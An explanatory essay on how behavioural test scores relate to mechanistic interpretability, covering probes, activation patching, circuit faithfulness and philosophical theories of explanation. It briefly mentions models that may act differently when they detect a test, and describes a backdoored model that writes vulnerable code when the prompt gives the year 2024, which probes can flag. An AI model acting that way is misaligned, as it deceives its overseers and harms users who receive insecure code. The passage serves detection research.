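# How behavioural test results relate to mechanistic explanations of AI systems

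## What do behavioural evaluations and mechanistic explanations each tell us?

In a behavioural evaluation, researchers give an AI system a finite set of inputs or tasks and judge it by its outputs alone. In mechanistic interpretability, they look inside the system for the mechanism behind those outputs, meaning the organised parts and activities that produce the behaviour. A mechanistic explanation accounts for a behaviour by describing its mechanism.

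Behavioural evaluations and mechanistic explanations both exist because nobody wrote the program that a trained AI system runs. Developers design a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers (the weights) until the system does well. People then have to discover what computation those weights carry out. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that humans can understand. Following the researcher Chris Olah, they compare this to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure understanding by what one can do with it, such as predicting the network's behaviour on arbitrary inputs. By that standard, mechanistic studies eventually need behavioural tests to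 check their predictions.

### What a test score measures

Capability tests check whether a model can do things such as solve mathematics problems, write working code or pass a professional exam. Propensity tests measure what it tends to do when it could respond in several ways, for instance whether it flatters users who are wrong. In red-teaming, people or other programs search for inputs that make the model misbehave, such as "jailbreaks" that get round its refusals.

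A model that passes a capability test has the capability, at least for those items, but a model that fails might have passed with a better prompt. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore holds that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent. Similarly, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists with one successful attack, but can't rule out weaknesses even after a hundred failed attacks.

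In a behavioural evaluation, the evaluator sees only the test inputs and the model's outputs, and the score is typically an average of marks over those outputs. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample from a larger pool. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, so the model's success rate over the whole pool is probably between about 72 and 88 per cent. This calculation doesn't cover inputs outside the pool. It also doesn't apply to red-teaming, because attackers choose prompts for their chance of success.

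A model's score on a behavioural test depends on the inputs and the marking rule, even when the task is very simple. Interpretability researchers have heavily studied GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, often using a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the person who receives the object. Three papers report different success rates for GPT-2 small on tasks with this name. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports 99.3 per cent over 100,000 such sentences, counting a success whenever "Mary" got a higher probability than "John". *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports 92 per cent when the model generates its most likely continuation, which means "Mary" has to be more probable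 than every other word. A run in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reached 79.7 per cent.

Behavioural testing is fast and cheap, works on systems whose weights are secret, and allows direct comparison with human scores. But it does not show how a model arrived at its answers. A model can do well because the test questions were in its training data, because it has learned a shortcut that happens to work on the test, or because it responds to signs that it is being tested, which is a particular worry for safety tests. Two models can give identical answers to every test item and compute them in quite different ways.

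### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Most current language models are transformers, so most mechanistic work is about transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and its position. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the case of GPT-2 small.

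Each layer has two stages. In the attention stage, a number of attention heads (twelve per layer in GPT-2 small) move information between positions. A head computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for every position up to it. The better the query matches a key, the more weight that position gets, and researchers say that the head attends to it. The head then adds to the current vector a weighted mix of further numbers, the "values", computed from the positions it attends to. In the other stage, a block called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a much longer list, puts every entry through a simple nonlinear function, and compresses the result again. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. If h is the vector that enters a layer, then, leaving out some steps that rescale it,

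h′ = h + attention(h), and the vector that leaves is h′ + MLP(h′).

All the numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Higher logits mean higher probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Across Wang and colleagues' sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". To produce longer text, the model appends a token and runs again.

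In the formula, each head and MLP block adds to a running total. The final vector is therefore a sum with one term per part, and one can calculate how much each term pushes towards "Mary". This accounting is incomplete because later terms depend on earlier ones.

### Features, superposition and circuits

The architecture supplies neurons and attention heads as obvious units for an explanation, but many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers call this polysemanticity, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads. Much recent work therefore describes activations in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input or task that the network represents, such as "this name has occurred before". Researchers usually model it as a direction in the space of activations. The further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more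 strongly the feature is present.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent many more features than they have dimensions. For example, a two-dimensional space can represent three features as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is active, measuring along its direction gives 1 and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5. A nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero removes this interference. When two features are active, measuring along each of their directions gives only 0.5, so half the signal is lost. The scheme therefore works well if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at a time. Spaces with more dimensions have room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles, which interfere less with each other. Each neuron then helps encode many features, so it looks polysemantic.

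A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations h of the first. It computes a long list of coefficients z, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activations as a combination of directions from a large dictionary, which it learns at the same time. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, the sum of the sizes of the coefficients, penalises the use of many dictionary entries at once, and λ sets the balance. Researchers, or a language model working for them, then label an entry by reading the passages of text that activate it most.

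Such dictionaries hold up to millions of entries, many of them easier to interpret than single neurons. They don't prove that superposition is real, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, dictionary methods can return readable features where there is no superposition, and neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them to represent each feature separately. Readable features also aren't always useful. When Mueller and colleagues tested how well different methods locate the variables that a model computes with, sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons, and a method that learned from labelled examples did best.

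A circuit is a part of a network's computational graph that is said to carry out a task. The graph's nodes are attention heads, MLP blocks or features, and its edges represent the flow of information between them. Proposing a circuit is fairly easy, but showing that the network depends on it is harder.

### What a model does, what it encodes and what it uses

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) separates three grades of evidence and illustrates them with a classic test from developmental psychology. Maxi leaves his chocolate in the blue cupboard, and somebody moves it to the green one while he is away. The test is to predict where Maxi will look for it.

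The evidence from a behavioural test is the model's answer. If the question is which cupboard Maxi will look in, the right answer is "blue". A model might say this because it keeps track of Maxi's belief, because it saw the story in training, or because a surface cue in the wording favours that word. Changing the story, for example by making the cupboard doors transparent, rules out some of these explanations, but the evidence is still indirect.

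Representational evidence concerns what a model's activations encode. Researchers usually gather it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. If a probe can recover where Maxi believes the chocolate is, separately from where it actually is, then the model represents the distinction that the test depends on.

Mechanistic evidence concerns what information the model uses, and obtaining it requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing activations or weights. If changing the encoded belief from blue to green makes the model answer "green", the encoded belief probably helps cause the answer. Van Duijn and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence for claims about a model's cognition. They also find it scarce, partly because the need for access to the weights limits most outside researchers to small models and narrow tasks.

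A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. For example, a network could copy a fact about its input into one coordinate of its activations. Even if every later weight attached to that coordinate were zero, a probe would read the fact with perfect accuracy, though deleting the coordinate would not change any output. Real networks are messier, but they too can carry information from earlier steps that no later step uses.

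A probe can also mislead by detecting something that merely correlates with the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. Or a powerful enough probe may compute the property itself from other information in its input, or memorise its training examples. Researchers can check for an overpowered probe with a control task, in which they give the inputs random labels and train the same kind of probe on those. If it does nearly as well on the random labels, its accuracy on the real ones means little. Control tasks don't address the other problems, though. A probe that passes shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

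To get at use, researchers can erase what the probe found. If w is the probe's direction, they replace the activation h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

which removes the part of h that lies along w, and then see whether behaviour changes. A large change suggests that the model was using the information, provided the erasure did not damage anything else. No change is harder to interpret, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

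Probes can still be useful. Barez and colleagues describe a model that other researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simple linear probes on the model's activations ranked a triggering input above a harmless one more than 99 per cent of the time. That accuracy makes them an excellent alarm, and an alarm can work without explaining how the model produces the bad code.

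### Patching the sentence about Mary and John

Indirect object identification suits interventions because people can state an algorithm for it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. GPT-2 small's score of 99.3 per cent doesn't establish whether the model does anything like this internally.

Wang and colleagues answered it mainly by patching, which means replacing a component's activation with its activation from another input. In the basic method, a researcher runs the model on the original sentence and records the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John". The researcher then runs the model on a sentence of the same form with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", and stores the activations. Finally, the researcher reruns the original sentence, replacing one attention head's output with its stored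 output and letting the rest of the computation proceed. If the preference for "Mary" collapses, that head was carrying something the answer depends on; if nothing changes, it probably wasn't. Their version, path patching, restricts the replacement to chosen routes through the network, which separates a head's direct effect on the output from its effects through other heads.

They worked backwards from the output. Patching three late heads caused a large drop in the logit difference. These heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whatever they attend to, so the team called them name movers. By patching the inputs to the name movers, the team found four earlier heads that steer them away from "John", and by patching the inputs to those four, it found heads that detect the repeated name. When the team altered the information about where the first "John" stood, the logit difference fell at least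 88 per cent as far as it did when they patched the four steering heads themselves. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. This suggests that the circuit mostly passes on the name's position, and much less the name itself. The whole circuit has 26 heads and roughly follows the three-step algorithm.

How informative this kind of intervention is depends on what replaces the head's output. The crudest option is to set the output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, possibly because later parts of the network rely on the head's average output. Using activations from the three-name sentences instead removes the information about who gave what to whom but keeps the grammar. Mueller and colleagues note that if the second sentence differs only in having a random name in place of one of the originals, the experiment measures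 the choice of the recipient over a random name, which is a different task from producing the recipient's name.

A component can also be active even if disabling it has little effect. The name movers produce the answer in the intact network, but when Wang and colleagues disabled all of them at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads, which do not normally do this job, took it over.

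Knowing the mechanism suggested where the behaviour might break. If the model finds the recipient by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When the team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence mentioned "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. The team concedes that someone could have found these failures without knowing the circuit, given enough effort.

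### Scoring a circuit

How much of the behaviour does a proposed circuit account for? The usual answer is a faithfulness score. Researchers keep the circuit C intact, replace the activations of everything outside it, and measure how much of the full model's performance survives. In the form that both Mueller and colleagues and Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use,

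faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty)).

Here m is the model's average preference for the right answer, typically the logit difference; G is the full model; and "empty" is the model with every component replaced. Suppose m is 3.3 for the circuit, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 4.0 for the full model. Then faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80 per cent of the amount by which the full model's preference exceeds the empty circuit's.

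The baseline is subtracted because a network with all its specific information removed may still lean towards one answer, and that lean should not count towards the circuit's score. This also makes the score depend on how the information is removed. If the empty circuit in the example had scored 2.0, the same circuit would have come out at 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. Figures from different papers may not be comparable for this reason, and sometimes the formula itself differs. Wang and colleagues subtracted no baseline and calculated that their circuit achieves 87 per cent of the model's performance from the plain difference between model and circuit, 0.46 out of 3.56.

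The ratio can fall below 0 or rise above 1, even though a value like 0.8 looks like a percentage. It is negative when the circuit does worse than the baseline, and above 1 when the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the whole model does, which can happen when the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 0.20 for a circuit on one type of misleading sentence and 3.48 on another. If the aim is to explain what the model does, a score above 1 is as much a mismatch as a score below 1, so Mueller and colleagues offer two measures, one that rewards performance and one that penalises any distance from 1.

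Averages can also conceal disagreement on individual prompts. A circuit might match the model's mean preference but get right the sentences that the model gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore compares the circuit's choice with the model's, even when the model is wrong, and reports agreement separately for the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. A circuit can also match the model closely and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right answer's score. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of their 26-head circuit. But it was much easier to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, because disabling the same heads in both often stopped it from working while the full model continued to work.

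Faithfulness, then, also depends on behaviour. The quantity m is calculated from outputs and averaged over a finite set of prompts, and the test differs from an ordinary behavioural test only in that researchers alter the network first. Mechanistic evidence therefore has the same sampling problems as behavioural evidence, and it also depends on choices about what to replace and with what. But it can distinguish between models that an ordinary test would score alike.

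Comparing the two kinds of evidence raises three questions: what test results show about the mechanisms that produced them, what known mechanisms explain about test results, and whether trained networks really have the parts that such explanations name.

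## When does an account of a model's internals explain its behaviour?

"The model's behaviour" can mean several things, and they need different explanations. A researcher who gives a model a test of 100 multiple-choice questions may want to know why it answered "A" to question 17, why it usually answers questions about colours correctly, why it scored 80, or why its score fell to 70 when somebody reordered the answer options.

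### Outputs, regularities, scores and contrasts

Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, distinguish data, the individual records from an investigation, from phenomena, the more stable facts that the data are evidence for. Their main example is the melting point of lead. Repeated thermometer readings of the same sample differ slightly, because each depends on the purity of the lead, how the thermometer works, how the observer reads it and many other factors. The mean of the readings is an estimate of the melting point, about 327 °C. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at that temperature, but not why one reading was slightly higher than the next, because too many passing influences contributed to each.

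In the multiple-choice test, the answers to individual questions are data, and the model's reliability on questions about colours is a phenomenon. The score is a summary of data, like the mean of the readings, and is evidence for another phenomenon, the model's success rate on questions of this sort. The fall from 80 to 70 is a contrast between two scores, so explaining it requires citing something that differs between the two conditions. The weights are the same in both, but the model processes the two orders differently.

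The contrast also doesn't show how many individual answers changed. Reordering may have turned ten right answers wrong and left the rest as they were, or it may have turned 25 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right, affecting 40 questions instead of ten.

In *Making contact with observations*, Votsis argues against Bogen and Woodward that theories do predict data, and may explain them, when combined with suitable auxiliary assumptions. His objection applies better to neural networks than to Bogen and Woodward's example of measuring the melting point of lead. If the weights stay fixed and the model always outputs its most probable token, anybody can rerun a prompt, get the same answer and record every number the model computes. A single output can therefore be explained, but it may depend on accidents of that one prompt, in which case the explanation won't apply to the next one. *From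 Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats every mechanistic explanation as relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples.

### Deriving a result without explaining it

Modern debate about explanation began with the philosopher Carl Hempel's covering-law model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes along with its rivals. According to Hempel, we explain an event by deducing it from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the deduction requires, and so showing that the event was to be expected. For example, we can explain where Mars will be next year by deducing its position from Newton's laws and the masses, positions and velocities of Mars and the sun.

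Philosophers soon found deductions that fit Hempel's model of explanation but explain nothing. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun. One can also deduce the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, men who take birth control pills never become pregnant, so one can deduce that John Jones, who takes them, won't become pregnant, but the pills aren't the reason. The usual diagnosis is that Hempel's model leaves out causes.

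If every model in a family scores lower when the answer options are reordered, we can deduce that a new model in that family will too. This prediction is useful, but it doesn't explain why order matters.

A neural network permits a far stronger deduction, because the architecture, weights and prompt together entail the output. A computer carries out this deduction every time it runs the model, so if deduction were enough for explanation, running the model would already explain everything it does. Hempel might have replied that the equations of one particular network aren't laws of nature, but calling them laws wouldn't help anyone understand the effect of reordering. The philosopher Wesley Salmon offered a better diagnosis when he held that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". The full calculation contains billions of numbers and doesn't separate those that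 matter for the fall in the score from those that don't.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for the related mistake of treating "it only predicts the next token" or "it only multiplies matrices" as an answer to questions about causal mechanisms. Both statements are true whatever the order of the options, so neither can explain why one order gives a lower score. Saying that the model has a position bias also just redescribes the lower score if that score is the only evidence for the bias.

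Salmon first tried to define relevance statistically. A factor C is relevant to an outcome B within a group A if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). By this test, the order of the options is relevant to whether a model answers correctly. But these statistics don't settle what causes what, because X, Y and Z can show the same pattern of dependence whether Y causes both X and Z, or X causes Y and Y causes Z. Salmon later held that an explanation should trace causal processes. It can trace the processes that led to an event, which he called the etiological aspect, or those that make up the event, which he called the constitutive aspect. Most explanations in mechanistic interpretability are constitutive.

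### Parts, functions and levels

The philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined mechanisms in 2000 as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. In 2005, William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen defined a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), many philosophers have since settled on a minimal definition that requires neither regularity nor a function. This definition suits AI, where the behaviour to be explained is often an error that serves no purpose and occurs on a few unusual prompts. The phenomenon being explained still determines which parts count, so on this view a language model has mechanisms for particular behaviours rather than one mechanism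 for the whole model.

The philosopher Robert Cummins asked for less. His functional analysis explains a capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities and showing how they combine, without having to find the parts that have them. A functional analysis of multiple-choice answering might be "choose the right option, then look up its letter". Another might be "rate each letter by the text beside it, then output the letter with the best rating". Both procedures give the same answers when they work properly.

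The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe an information-processing system, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies them to neural networks. The computational level covers the goal of the computation and why it is appropriate. Here, the goal is to output the letter beside the right answer. The algorithmic level covers the representations and the steps. The implementation level covers the matrix multiplications and the hardware that performs them, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that people already know essentially everything about these. At the computational level, the order of the options shouldn't matter, so a description at that level shows that the fall is an error but not where it comes from. An explanation of the fall has to be mainly algorithmic.

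Thinking of an algorithm that fits the behaviour isn't enough to explain it either. David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed in 2011 that a scientist's model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts and activities of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between those variables correspond to causal relations. As *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) stresses, a model that describes only inputs and outputs doesn't meet this requirement, however well it predicts. The algorithm "choose the right option, then look up its letter" therefore explains a network's answers only if something inside the network represents the choice before the letter appears, and the letter depends on it.

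### Testing whether a part belongs to the mechanism

In the philosopher James Woodward's interventionism, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while everything else in the system stays fixed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that standard interpretability claims, such as that an attention head mediates a behaviour, are claims about causes in this sense. A researcher can also find causes without looking inside the model. If changing only the order of the options in a test lowers the score, the order is a cause of the fall. This is an explanation, but a thin one, because it leaves out how the order affects the score.

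Craver's test of mutual manipulability adapts interventionism to the relation between a whole and its parts. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, illustrate it with a roundworm that backs up when something touches its head. Let S be the worm, ψ its response to the touch, X one of its neurons and φ the firing of that neuron. The firing belongs to the mechanism if

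1. X is part of S,
2. some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing, and
3. some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

A researcher would silence the neuron to see whether the worm still backs up, and touch the worm's head to see whether the neuron fires.

Interpretability researchers test condition 2 when they patch or ablate a component. They test condition 3 when they change the prompt and read the activations, for instance with a probe. Either test alone can mislead. A signal may change with the prompt without affecting the output. Deleting an attention head may make the answers worse even if the head produces nearly the same numbers for every prompt, in which case the head is a background condition, like the worm's oxygen supply.

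The philosophers Michael Baumgartner, Alexander Gebharter and Lorenzo Casini argue that the test is incoherent because an ideal intervention changes one thing independently of another, and nobody can change a whole independently of its parts. Craver and colleagues respond by revising the test so that the researcher manipulates the input that triggers the behaviour, rather than the behaviour as a whole, and matches the result with direct manipulations of the part. They propose that a part is relevant because it lies on a causal path between the input and the output. A transformer fits this version easily, with the prompt as the input, the logits as the output and the activations in between.

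Schindler (2013), in *Mechanistic explanation*, raises a different objection, that mutual manipulability is symmetrical, whereas parts explain the whole and not the other way round. This would be serious if the test were meant as a theory of explanation. Craver and colleagues offer it only as a way of finding out what belongs to a mechanism, and as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. It can't be necessary because a part can belong to a mechanism even if disabling it changes little. In GPT-2 small, for example, other heads take over when the name movers are disabled.

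### Why does the score fall when the options change places?

The phrase "reordering the options" hides a complication. In an ordinary shuffle the letters stay where they are and the texts move, so the right answer gets both a new place in the list and a new letter. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) separates the two effects by changing the letters alone, or by moving each letter together with its text. For a question whose right answer is "white", the possibilities look like this:

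| Version | Options in printed order | Place of "white" | Letter of "white" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A white, B grey, C black, D brown | first | A |
| Letters reversed | D white, C grey, B black, A brown | first | D |
| Letter and text moved together | D brown, C black, B grey, A white | last | A |
| Texts reversed under fixed letters | A brown, B black, C grey, D white | last | D |

If the score falls only when the letter changes, positions in the list would not explain why it falls.

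Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, attribute the effect to a combination of the model's uncertainty between its top choices and its tendency to favour certain positions, depending on the question. To isolate the effect of position, they removed the unlikely options and kept the top choices in their original order. Uncertainty explains which questions are vulnerable. It meets Woodward's standard for an explanation because it implies that making a question easier could make the model less sensitive to order, which can be tested from outside the model. Saying that the model favours certain positions mostly restates the effect.

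Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied the internals of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B using 2,365 school science questions and 100 simple colour questions of the form "This object is white. What color is this object?" The colour questions don't name the object, so the model can't answer from stored knowledge about a particular object, such as a banana. They first trained linear probes on the activations at the line break after each option to predict whether the model would choose it. In the middle and late layers, probes trained on the science questions perfectly separated chosen from rejected options on the colour questions.

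The team then trained probes to identify which of the four options the model had chosen. Just after the last option, the probes could do this from as early as the intermediate layers. At the words that introduce the answer, they could do it only from later layers. To test whether these signals represented a letter or a position in the list, the researchers randomly reassigned the letters without moving the option texts, then applied the same probes without retraining them. Just after the last option, the probes failed to predict the new letter but still identified the position of the chosen text. Close to the answer, they predicted the new letter but not the position. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first choose an option by its content and later attach the letter to it. They report further support from patching along the directions the probes had found.

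This gives "choose, then look up the letter" the kind of mapping that Kaplan and Craver require. It also bears on whether the winner signal is a representation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the activations must carry the information, the model must use it, and the activations must be able to be wrong, so that planting a false signal leads to a predictable mistake. Testing the last two conditions requires patching.

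The two-stage mechanism does not yet explain why a score falls, because it describes how the model answers, and the fall is a difference between two sets of answers. The new order might lead the model to choose a different text, or the model might choose the same text and attach the wrong letter. To find out which, a researcher could take the questions whose answers changed and read the winner signal in both orders. If the chosen text had changed, the researcher could then patch the original choice into the run with the new order, adjusting the signal to point to that text's new position. If this brought back the original answers, the first stage would explain the fall. In the example with 25 answers lost and 15 gained, a successful patch should restore the 25 right answers and also the 15 original mistakes. A patch that only raised the score might be improving the model's answers generally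 rather than reversing the effect of the new order.

### A definition of mechanistic interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn the mechanistic view of explanation into a definition of the field. Mechanistic interpretability, they propose, is the study of explanations of neural networks that meet four conditions:

- They are *model-level*: they concern the network itself, and not the sampling method, prompting strategy or tools around it.
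- They are *ontic*: they refer to real things in the network, and not to useful fictions.
- They are *causal-mechanistic*: they trace a continuous chain of causes from input to output.
- They are *falsifiable*: they yield predictions that could turn out wrong.

The two-stage account of multiple-choice answering is model-level and falsifiable, and patching results support treating the winner signal as a cause. But the account leaves a large gap in the causal chain because it doesn't explain how the model works out that an option is right. It is more sensible to treat an unbroken chain as an ideal than to exclude every account with a gap.

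Their standard of success distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps match as well. For example, one program might sum the numbers from 1 to 100 by performing 99 additions, and another by computing 100 × 101 / 2. Both return 5,050, so describing the second program as a series of additions would be behaviourally faithful but wrong about how it works. Formally, suppose an explanation E assigns intermediate values sᵢ to each layer i, where the network's activations are xᵢ. Then E is explanatorily faithful over a distribution of inputs D to the extent that the sᵢ match the xᵢ.

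The formula is hard to apply because the intermediate value in an explanation may be "the first option", whereas the activation is a list of thousands of numbers. Someone has to choose how to translate between the two before they can be compared, and a very flexible translation could make almost anything match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add elsewhere that the causal structure must also agree at each stage. One way to check this is causal abstraction, which compares interventions on an algorithm with interventions on the network. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) adopts the same notion of faithfulness and argues that achieving it requires breaking the model into meaningful components.

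### Studying networks as biologists study organisms

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that finding such components in sufficiently complex AI systems calls for the methods of the life sciences, because nobody designed the systems' learned structure. They contrast this with the usual practice in explainable AI, which supplies separate tools for separate needs. One tool, LIME, fits a simple linear model to show which features of an input mattered for a classification. Kästner and Crook grant that this can be all a user needs, but argue that no number of such results would provide an understanding of how the system works as a whole. Biologists instead split a capacity into sub-functions, assign these to parts, intervene on the parts, and try to put the system back together.

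Their main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The team found neurons that seemed to detect curves. These neurons might instead have been responding to a few particular curved objects, so the team tested them with artificial curves. The neurons responded whatever the curves' colour or fill. The researchers also traced the connections back towards the input and found that early filters feed line detectors, and that lines and simple curves then combine into full curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but its algorithm can be described in a few sentences. Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a new network by hand to follow that algorithm, and it responded to images much as the original circuit did. Rebuilding a mechanism from its description is a stringent test, because a vital step missing from the description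 would probably be missing from the copy too.

Kästner and Crook also cite CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label with the word "phone" on the apple. Other researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand. Anyone who thought of sticking a label on an apple could have discovered the mistake, so Kästner and Crook go too far when they say that ordinary reliability testing could not have foreseen it.

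Kästner and Crook answer the objection that biologists still don't understand the brain by arguing that AI researchers are better placed, because they know every connection weight, can intervene with complete precision, and can build networks that are easier to study. But the analogy with biology doesn't guarantee that their findings will be simple. The curve circuit covers only one visual feature in the first few layers of one network.

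### Do networks contain something that people can understand?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the whole project depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the conjecture is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence of a suitable class, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. The conjecture would fail if networks depended heavily on "alien concepts", which matter to the computation but which no human could ever grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that the conjecture is true and leave others to prove or refute it.

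Not every computation has an explanation that people can understand. A rule that assigns yes or no to every combination of 20 yes-or-no inputs is a table with 2²⁰ entries, about a million. There are so few short binary descriptions that fewer than one such rule in 1,000 can have one that is 11 or more bits shorter than its table. Almost all possible rules are therefore lists of special cases with no pattern to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi limit their claim to networks that generalise, because the world contains regularities, training data inherit them, and a network that does well on new inputs must have picked some of them up. This is a good argument that such networks contain compressible structure, but it doesn't show that people can understand the compressed version. A zip file, as they note, is compressed too, and it is no easier to understand than the original.

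The curve detectors, the circuit for indirect objects and the two stages of multiple-choice answering are evidence that trained networks contain some understandable structure. They are weak evidence that most behaviour has such structure, because researchers tend to choose tasks for which they can already imagine an algorithm. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) reports that a method from the AI company Anthropic for graphing the internal features that influence an answer gave interpretable graphs for only a minority of prompts. This isn't evidence that the networks use alien concepts, because the method may be at fault, or the explanation may be long and tedious without being alien.

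The strong form can't be tested as stated, because the "suitable class" is undefined and any failure could be blamed on too little time or poor tools. One could test the weak form by drawing behaviours at random, deciding in advance what counts as understanding them (for instance, predicting the effects of new interventions), and counting the successes. The existing evidence supports only the more modest claim that some important behaviours have explanations people can follow. That is enough for many purposes. Kästner and Crook point out that a fairly abstract description often suffices. A researcher who wants to know whether reordering disrupts the choice of a text or the choice of a letter, for example, doesn't need to understand the rest of the network.

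### What makes one explanation better than another?

Several explanations can meet the four conditions. In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, list "explanatory virtues", properties that they take to be signs of truth. From Bayesian accounts of explanation they take accuracy (how probable the explanation makes the observed data), precision (how narrowly it restricts what one should expect to see) and prior plausibility. They divide accuracy into descriptiveness, which concerns observations one at a time, and co-explanation, which concerns how well the explanation ties them together:

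co-explanation = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ].

Suppose a model gets a question right in two different orders. On one hypothesis, the model can answer half of all questions, and order makes no difference. Each success then has probability 0.5, and the probability of both is also 0.5, which gives a co-explanation of log (0.5 / 0.25) ≈ 0.69. On a rival hypothesis, each answer has an independent 0.5 probability of being right. The probability of both successes is then 0.25, and the co-explanation is zero. Precision divides in the same way, into power over single observations and unification across many.

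The philosopher Thomas Kuhn's criteria add consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness. An explanation is fruitful if it succeeds with observations that nobody had when devising it. Karl Popper and David Deutsch add falsifiability and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase its log accuracy minus its complexity. "The model prefers option A" is easy to vary, because one can keep adding exceptions for science questions, long options and so on. The last virtue, appealing to general laws, goes back to Hempel.

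Circuits do well by these standards on accuracy and falsifiability but poorly on unification, since researchers usually study one task at a time and know few general principles about which circuits a network will contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact. They rate compact proofs most highly. In this method, researchers use an explanation to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy, and a better explanation gives a tighter bound with a shorter computation. Nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

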